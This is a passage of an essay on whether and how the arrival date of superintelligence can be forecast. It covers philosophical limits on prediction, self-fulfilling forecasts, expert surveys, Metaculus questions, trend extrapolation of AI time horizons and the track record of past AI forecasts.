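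A system that can't control a robot doesn't qualify under these rules, although whether general intelligence requires a body is disputed. A separate question about "weakly general" AI leaves out the model car, but requires the system to explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Chen and colleagues would consider neither the car nor the game necessary for general intelligence.

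Precise rules can also delay an answer. The weaker question requires a good score on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, from a system with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. The limit is a sensible precaution against memorisation, but outsiders can rarely check what a company trained its model on, and data drawn from much of the internet probably includes ten or more exams. A model could therefore be far better at mathematics than the rule requires and still not qualify.

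Someone also has to run the tests and announce the results, so the official date may be months after a system first had the required abilities. It may never come if nobody runs one of the required tests, such as the one on an old video game. Forecasters who know this are partly predicting what testers and the question's administrators will do. Their answers are still useful, but a date from Metaculus applies only to the question as worded.

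### If progress were very fast

Vagueness would matter much less if Good's intelligence explosion took machines from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks. Suppose people disagree about whether "far" means working ten times as fast as the best human or a thousand times as fast, at the same quality. Going from the first speed to the second takes between six and seven doublings. If machines double their speed every six months, the two dates are more than three years apart. If they double it every week, the dates are less than seven weeks apart, and hardly anyone would care which one was used.

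This argument assumes that progress keeps getting faster. If the first generation of machines takes a year to design its successor and each later generation takes half as long, any number of generations fits into two years. If each instead takes 10% longer than the last, the first ten take about 16 years. Better machine designers might also have to wait for experiments, new chips or power stations.

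The improvement would have to be broad, too. If machines became vastly better at mathematics and programming but only slightly better at economic policy, people would still argue over whether they met the standard of "practically every field". A fast explosion would also have to be visible. Companies can use their best models internally before releasing them, so outsiders might learn of the change late, from its effects. They could then date the arrival to within a short period, though they might not have recognised it at the time.

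Altman's claim in July that the singularity had begun is a partial test of this view. If an explosion had already made machines far better than people at almost everything, it should have been obvious within weeks that the threshold had been crossed. But in November, he and Brockman were still discussing superintelligence as something companies could decide not to build.

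## Whether the date could be predicted in principle

Even if an agreed definition gave superintelligence an exact date of arrival, people might still be unable to predict that date. The only obstacle may be a lack of evidence, but some philosophers and economists have argued that nobody can predict certain events, however good the evidence. The arrival of superintelligence seems to be one of those events, because it depends on future discoveries and on how people react to forecasts of it.

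### Foreseeing what nobody knows yet

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Historicism was his name for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict history from scientific laws. He argued against it in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
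3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. No scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore misconceived.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Popper found convincing in itself because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If physicists could predict next year's theory in full, they would have the theory this year. He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge either.

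Popper limited his claim to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence, so economists, for example, can still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. This exception is little help in forecasting superintelligence, which probably depends on discoveries that nobody has made.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a story in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster answers by describing a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents the wheel. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because making the prediction would require already having the concept.

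Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper gets his result from a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then by definition nobody has any of it now. The article compares this to a professor who tells students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers they don't know, which doesn't establish that the exam contains any such questions. The objection is correct, but it doesn't help much with predicting the date, since nobody has yet shown how to build a superintelligence.

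A more useful reply, which the article mentions but doesn't pursue, is that people can know roughly what is coming without knowing the details. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. The date of a discovery can also be easier to predict than its content. For decades, people have found a new largest known prime number every few years. Nobody can name the next one without discovering it, but someone is likely to find it within ten years.

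MacIntyre's forecaster describes the wheel's parts, and so invents the wheel instead of predicting its invention. He could have predicted that two people would soon be able to move a stone that now takes twenty, which describes what the invention does without inventing it. Definitions of superintelligence also describe what the invention does. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine this way in 1965, without knowing how to build one.

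Popper's claim about predictors has a similar limit. A computer that needs until tomorrow to finish a calculation can't print the answer today, but it can often estimate how long the rest will take, as a progress bar does. No program can do this correctly for every calculation, because such a program would solve the halting problem, but many calculations run at a steady enough pace for the remaining time to be estimated.

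### Dates inferred from trends

A forecaster who knows nothing about the missing discoveries could still extend a trend in what machines can do. Popper objected to this too. He distinguished scientific laws, which are universal, from trends, which can change or reverse when the conditions behind them change. Astronomers can predict eclipses far in advance because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, argues that forecasts based on trends are unreliable because we can never be sure that we know all the conditions on which a trend depends, so we can't tell how long it will last.

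The list of unsettled six-state busy beaver machines has shrunk rapidly since 2023. Nobody could have written out the future proofs in 2023, but a forecast that the list would keep shrinking would have been right. Predicting when the list will be empty is much harder, because hard cases such as Antihydra may stay unsettled for a long time. The arrival of superintelligence may be similarly hard to predict. If machines need a new idea to overtake people in a few important fields, we can't tell from steady progress in all the others when that idea will come.

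This kind of ignorance makes a forecast less certain, but a forecaster can still give a probability. Suppose superintelligence requires either one more discovery or five, made one after another, and the forecaster considers the two cases equally likely. Suppose also that each discovery takes four years on average and is equally likely to come at any moment. The chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years is then about 92% if it requires one discovery and 11% if it requires five. The overall probability is the average of the two, about 51%.

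The forecaster doesn't need to know what any of the discoveries are, but the calculation is only as good as the guesses that go into it. Someone who was sure that twenty discoveries were missing would get an answer close to zero.

### Vinge's horizon and his dates

People sometimes confuse Popper's argument with a claim Vinge (1993) made in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected the new minds to drive progress much faster than people can, and thought the result would be as different from our past as we are from other animals. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

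This claim, like Vinge's principle that people can't predict a smarter agent's exact moves, is about what happens after superintelligence arrives. Neither rules out predicting roughly when it will arrive, just as sailors can know roughly when they will reach a coast that nobody has mapped.

Vinge predicted superintelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge also gave a range of dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

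Vinge based his prediction largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, and that computers might therefore fall short by a factor of up to ten billion. Vinge accepted that if the minority was right, the singularity might never happen.

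In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) kept to his 1993 prediction that superintelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. As of December 2026, that range has about four years left. He was right that it wouldn't happen before 2005, and 2030 seems less far-fetched than it did in 1993, when no computer had yet beaten a world chess champion in a match. But a 25-year range is a modest test of foresight, and the prediction could still be wrong. If it is, that would be evidence against using hardware trends to predict the date, but it wouldn't show that no method could work.

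It may also be hard to tell whether he was right. In his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he accepted that a slow transition could take years and that people might disagree about when it began and ended.

Vinge's wall could make the date itself hard to predict if it begins before superintelligence arrives. Machines slightly better than human researchers might do most of the work of building a machine far better than any human, and people would find it hard to predict how quickly that work would go. This would hardly matter if the work took a few weeks, but if it took ten years, it could be the most uncertain part of the forecast.

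### Forecasts that change the date

Unlike an eclipse forecast, a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive could change the date, because investors, companies and governments may act on it. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting is impossible because any forecast people took seriously would change the activity it was meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and it fills up.

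Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the economist Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections the same year, replied that a public forecast can come true even if people react to it. Suppose that announcing the year f causes superintelligence to arrive in the year

2030 + 0.5 × (2040 − f)

One possible reason is that an early date alarms governments, which slow the work down, while a late date reassures them. Announcing 2030 leads to arrival in 2035, and announcing 2040 leads to arrival in 2030, so both forecasts are wrong. But if the forecaster announces 2033⅓ (about the start of May 2033), the formula gives 2030 + 0.5 × 6⅔ = 2033⅓, and the forecast is correct.

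The general argument assumes that all possible arrival dates lie within fixed limits, such as 2030 and 2040, and that the arrival date depends continuously on the announced date, so it never jumps. If the forecaster announces the earliest possible date, superintelligence can't arrive before it, so the arrival date minus the announced date is positive or zero. If the forecaster announces the latest possible date, this difference is negative or zero. Since the difference never jumps, it must be exactly zero for some announcement, which therefore comes true.

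The proof shows that a correct announcement exists, but someone still has to find it. A forecaster who knew the formula could solve it. One who didn't could announce a date, see how plans changed and revise it. Starting from 2040, the revised dates would be 2030, 2035, 2032.5 and 2033.75, with the error halving each time. This works because moving the announcement by a year moves the arrival by only half a year. If it moved the arrival by two years, each revision would double the error, although a correct announcement would still exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar condition for AI models that developers retrain after people have reacted to their predictions.

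In practice, a small change in the announced date may cause a large change in how people react. Suppose an announced date before 2035 leads governments to impose a long pause, which delays superintelligence until 2043. If the announced date is 2035 or later, they do nothing and it arrives in 2032. No announced date can then be correct.

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think the result rarely applies because continuous reactions are so unrealistic. The economist Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

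Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can be right on average even when reactions jump, by choosing forecasts partly at random. In the example, the forecaster could announce the last day of 2034 with probability 3/11 and the first day of 2035 with probability 8/11. The average arrival date would be (3 × 2043 + 8 × 2032) / 11 = 2035, which matches the announcements almost exactly, but each individual forecast would be wrong by either about eight years or about three. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass strict tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. The method also has to learn from many forecasts and their outcomes, and the first arrival of superintelligence will happen only once.

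People can't react to a forecast they haven't heard, so someone who wrote down a date and kept it secret could be right even in the example with the pause. Individual forecasters with little influence are in a similar position. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, in a model of a prediction market where each trader has only a small weight, the market's forecast comes close to one that would come true.

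A forecast can also come true because people believe it. Suppose investors would buy enough computers to build superintelligence in 2032 if they expected it that year, but would spend so little if they expected it in 2045 that it would take until then. Either forecast would be correct, and an influential forecaster would in effect choose the date.

The date also depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. AI companies might agree to slow their work, for example, but nobody knows whether they will or how long a slowdown would last. MacIntyre considered such decisions another source of unpredictability, because people who are still choosing between two actions can't predict their own choice. If they knew it, they would already have decided. Other people can still estimate the odds of each choice, as they do before elections.

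Vinge expected bans to fail because they would only ensure that someone else built the machines first. Even if he was right that nobody can prevent superintelligence, a five-year delay would make a precise forecast of its date wrong.

### Whether anything will serve as a fire alarm

In his 2017 blog post *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that experts can rarely tell how close a major technology is until it has almost arrived, and that no sign of AGI's approach will convince everyone at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, quoted from the post in its *October 2017 Newsletter*.

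The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but five of the eight groups of three did nothing. Students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes this fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected every sign of progress towards AGI to be open to argument, like smoke that might be steam.

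His historical examples are scientists and inventors who were close to a breakthrough without knowing it. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they built a working aeroplane. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one three years later.

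Yudkowsky thinks experts judge how far away a technology is by how hard the work feels with their current tools. It can feel just as hard two years before a breakthrough as fifty. But tools improve, and by his estimate, a computer science graduate in 2017 could do in a week much of what was barely possible for anyone in machine learning five years earlier. People outside the leading project are also unaware of its latest ideas.

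He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50% to 60%, and within months a new one reached about 70%. The prediction still held when he wrote the essay, but he took the panel's hesitation as a sign that their confidence about AGI didn't come from a worked-out model of progress.

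A comment below the essay offers a less damning explanation for the experts' mistakes. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the 1 comes up. So even the best possible forecast can give no warning. If powered flight had had a 2% chance of being invented each year, Wright's estimate of fifty years would have been the correct average, but there would still have been about a 4% chance of success within two years.

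Yudkowsky's examples can't show how often experts are wrong, because people remember the surprises, not the inventions that seemed fifty years away and took fifty years. He accepts that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. His account of Fermi, who already knew how to produce a chain reaction three months before the first one, shows that an insider can see an invention coming. The essay makes a good case for distrusting confident long-range forecasts, but it doesn't show that prediction is impossible. Yudkowsky writes only that confident predictions more than a year or two ahead are "rarely possible".

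Grace (2021) disputes his account of how people respond to danger. In a filmed version of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room while a real fire alarm rang. She thinks fear of embarrassment slows people but doesn't paralyse them, because evidence builds up and a few people speak out early, which makes it easier for others to do the same. *Beyond fire alarms*, a summary of her argument, lists climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons among the risks that people came to take seriously without a single moment when worrying became acceptable.

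Later events partly support both Yudkowsky and Grace. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that machines have passed several milestones once proposed as signs that AGI was near, including chess, Go and the Turing test, without general agreement that it was. Yudkowsky predicted this. But he also expected that people would never be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking foolish, and by 2025 the heads of major AI companies were publicly saying that even superintelligence was close. No single event made this acceptable, which fits Grace's account better. If human-level AI already exists, as Chen and colleagues claim, it arrived without an agreed alarm; if not, people have begun to discuss its approach openly before it arrives.

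### Which obstacles are absolute

One of these arguments shows that nobody can foresee the complete design of the first superintelligence without already having discovered it. Another shows that no publicly announced date can come true if people's reactions to the announcement shift abruptly at the wrong date. But neither rules out privately holding a well-founded probability that superintelligence will arrive by 2035.

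The other arguments show only that such a probability is hard to estimate. Trends can break, experts can misjudge how much work remains, and companies may decide to slow down. Forecasters can allow for this by giving wider ranges or by stating conditions, such as "by 2035, if companies don't agree to slow down". Popper did not object to conditional predictions, although he would still have doubted any that depended on future discoveries. The width of the range should depend on the evidence and on how accurate similar forecasts have been.

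## How forecasters have estimated the date, and how they have fared

Forecasters have put probabilities on the date mainly by asking people who might know and by extending measured trends. Few have asked about superintelligence itself. Most chose an easier threshold, such as a machine that can do any job, and these thresholds differ so much that two forecasts can be decades apart without contradicting each other.

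### Surveys of AI researchers

Computer scientists have polled one another about when machines will match human intelligence since at least the early 1970s. As Müller and Bostrom recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. Twenty years was the choice of 17%, fifty years of 19%, and more than fifty of a quarter. At a 2006 conference, 41% of voters thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

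Müller and Bostrom's survey, run in 2012 and 2013, was unusual in asking about superintelligence separately. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that matches or beats a typical person in most professions. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied. The median estimates gave such a machine a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents then assumed that it existed and estimated how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty.

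These answers leave the date of superintelligence open. They are consistent with any chance from about 38% to just under 90% that it arrives by 2070. The lower bound is 0.5 × 0.75, which assumes that the second step takes equally long whenever the first one happens. The upper bound follows because the median respondent didn't give even the easier threshold a 90% chance until 2075.

The answers also depended on who replied. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most-cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. The conference group gave a 90% chance that superintelligence would arrive within thirty years of the first threshold, and the most-cited authors gave a 50% chance.

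The largest series of surveys comes from the research group AI Impacts. For its 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task better than people and at a lower cost, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Together with the first round, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, the series gives these dates:

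| Round | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation are 69 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 26 years later.

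Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several reasons. People asked about occupations first had to think about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name one that machines would take over last. Some may have had physical work in mind, or pictured employers replacing their staff, although the question was only about what would be feasible. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

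A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, such as ten or twenty years ahead, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities, such as 50%. For tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17. The date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. Many respondents probably had no settled estimate and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind.

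Other surveys have used different thresholds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked researchers when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could meet this threshold and still fail at some jobs altogether.

### Expert panels and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions about AGI made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. To count as AGI under its demanding definition, a commercial system must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation better than about nine in ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

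The median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group considered 80% likely. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The panellists were also forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so their dates depend partly on how cautious they expected the panel to be.

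Users of Metaculus expect much earlier dates. In July 2026, their median for "weakly general" AI was September 2027, which had moved by less than a month since October 2025. Their median for general AI, which also has to assemble the model car, was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

On the same site, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* asks how long after weak AGI superintelligence would arrive. It defines a system as superintelligent if it can do any task that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, or can design other systems that can. The tasks include sports and cooking as well as science, but the system only has to match the best human. In November 2024, users' median forecast was 42 months, with a 25% chance of less than about 12 months and a 25% chance of more than 11.8 years.

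Adding 42 months to September 2027 gives March 2031, but this is only a rough guide because the two medians come from different years. Also, the median of a sum is usually later than the sum of the medians when long delays are more likely than equally large time savings. A similar question, Barnett's *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, concerns a superintelligent "oracle", which only answers questions. Its median was about 20 months in December 2024 and 22 in October 2025.

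### Extending a trend to a threshold

A forecaster who starts from measurements depends less on how a question is worded, but still has to decide what level a trend must reach. In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra based that threshold on biology. Cotra tried to date "transformative" AI, which would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, by estimating how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.

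Cotra's lowest estimate was the computing that a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. The highest was the computing that animals' nervous systems did over all of evolution, about 10^41. Cotra weighted these and several estimates in between, then worked out when somebody could afford that much computing, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. The median date was about 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040.

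The highest and lowest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, or about 56 doublings. Even if the amount of computing people can afford doubled every year, it would reach the highest anchor about 56 years after the lowest. By most outside estimates, GPT-4's training used more computing than the lowest anchor, but GPT-4 did not transform the economy, so at least that anchor was too low.

Later forecasters mostly turned to something closer to ability, METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model can complete. If the present time horizon is h₀ and it doubles every d months, then after t months it is h₀ × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to a threshold H and solving for t gives

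date = now + d × log₂(H / h₀)

The date is not very sensitive to the threshold because it depends on the threshold's logarithm. With a doubling time of six months, a hundredfold difference in the threshold moves the date by 0.5 × log₂(100), or 3.3 years. If one forecaster thinks a machine needs to handle month-long projects and another thinks it needs to handle eight-year projects, their dates would be little more than three years apart.

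Uncertainty about the doubling time matters more when the threshold is far away, because it applies to every doubling still to come. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, which is 3.3 years if each takes four months and 6.7 years if each takes eight. A millionfold rise takes about twenty doublings, so the range widens to between 6.7 and 13.3 years.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, changed both inputs. Its threshold was an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using the AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon this would require from three years to one, and the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

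The 80% time horizon was then about 1.5 hours. If a year is 2,000 working hours, the formula gives a wait of 5.5 years with the old inputs and 3.5 years with the new ones. The lower threshold accounts for about nine months of the difference and the faster doubling for the rest. Kokotajlo's published median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both dates are more than a year earlier than the formula implies, in part because progress can accelerate in the group's model.

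By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had come to see "huge weaknesses" in this method (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They found it unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. If none does, H is infinite and steady doubling never reaches it. They added two other measures to the model: AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers.

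### When AI speeds up its own development

If AI helps to build better AI, the doubling time itself gets shorter. Say the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months

At this accelerating pace, ten doublings take 39 months instead of 60. Any number of doublings takes less than 60 months in total, so the time horizon would pass every finite threshold within five years. Nothing real can grow like that for long, so the assumption must fail at some point. While it holds, though, the choice of threshold has little effect on the date. Beyond ten doublings, raising the threshold a hundredfold delays the date by less than a year, compared with 3.3 years under steady growth.

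The date now depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, a figure nobody can measure well. If each takes 95% as long, ten doublings take 48 months. If each takes 5% longer than the last, perhaps because researchers run short of chips or ideas, ten doublings take 75 months. A forecaster also has to avoid counting AI's help twice, since a recently measured doubling time already includes any speedup from AI.

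*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a widely read scenario based on this kind of feedback. In it, machines go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. These are compatible, since a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think it 60% likely that superintelligence will come after 2028.

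The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition. The model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

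In November, new evidence moved the dates the other way. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though any figure from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

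They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to superintelligence, which would also require AI to be better by a wide margin. In ten months, the group went from expecting automated coding in the early 2030s to expecting automated research, a harder goal, in 2027.

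Lifland and colleagues checked this against several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, because these methods rely on much of the same recent data from METR and Anthropic. One method extrapolates from the speed-up that staff report from using AI. METR (2026) warns against taking such reports literally, because people in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

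In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also changed his mind and now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many sceptics remain.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the best-known study of old predictions, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each date to a single year and compared it with the year of the prediction. Over a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The predictions looked much the same whether they came from experts or non-experts, and whether they had already failed or were still open.

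Forecasters still give similar distances. Müller and Bostrom's respondents put even odds about 27 years ahead, and AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put them 24 years ahead. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a date 24 years ahead. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were an exception, at 45 years. The pattern is suspicious because the remaining time should shrink as the event gets closer, but it doesn't prove that any particular forecast is wrong.

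Predictions of human-level AI are hard to score, because one for 2040 can't fail before then. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance of such a machine by 2022, so its absence that year was the outcome to expect from that forecast. Forecasts of smaller events are easier to check. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%, and an AI reached that standard in July 2025.

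Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people, made around the start of that year, with what happened. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3.

| Question | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
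| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Progress beat the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two of them. Revenue was almost twice the forecast, partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure. Public concern was less than a third of the forecast.

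Forecasters have done worse over longer periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own, which had been more optimistic than those of most of the other forecasters. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

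The panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had a similar experience. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured one of 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. Over 1,000 researchers answered AI Impacts' latest survey, in December 2024. Their median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

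Experts have also disagreed widely about how soon AI will solve a Millennium problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of doing so by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that safety measures lag behind partly because capabilities arrive sooner than experts expect.

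People who expected very fast progress, by contrast, have tended to overestimate its pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable parts of their scenario were happening at about 65% of the pace they had described, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The scenario, published in April 2025, placed the run from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, which was then 21 to 33 months away. At 65% of the pace, it would take 32 to 51 months, so the run would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would fall between August 2027 and the end of 2028. This calculation assumes a constant pace and can't test the later part of the scenario, where most of the acceleration happens.

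Prominent individuals have a mixed record. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five well-known predictions, and only the one about the olympiad had come true. One that failed was Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their fame are a poor sample, though. Todd's wider review found that the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

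### Whether the forecasts carry information

In the survey about 2025, the median forecast was more accurate than an assumption of no change on all five benchmarks and on revenue. On Cybench, for example, the forecast was 20 points below the actual result, while the starting score was 47 points below it. Predicting no change would have been more accurate only on public concern. So forecasters can anticipate at least a year of progress on a well-defined measure, even if they tend to underestimate it.

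Forecasting is also getting better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers do not yet know how far this success extends to other kinds of question. When superintelligence will arrive is not an ordinary question, because it has never arrived before and people disagree about what would count.

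The main reason for doubt is that the successful forecasts were of the trend, while the date also depends on the threshold. Half of the forecasters in the 2025 survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted the year's benchmark results about as well as those who expected this later, so we can't tell from a good record on benchmarks whose date is right.

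Past errors are also large enough to make the date of AGI uncertain. If the expert panel's forecast of 24 years to AGI were off by the same proportion as the AI researchers' forecast for a great mathematical result, AGI would arrive in under two years. If progress instead ran at 75% of the expected pace, as it has compared with AI 2027, AGI would take 32 years. There is no strong reason to expect either error for AGI, but the record doesn't rule them out.

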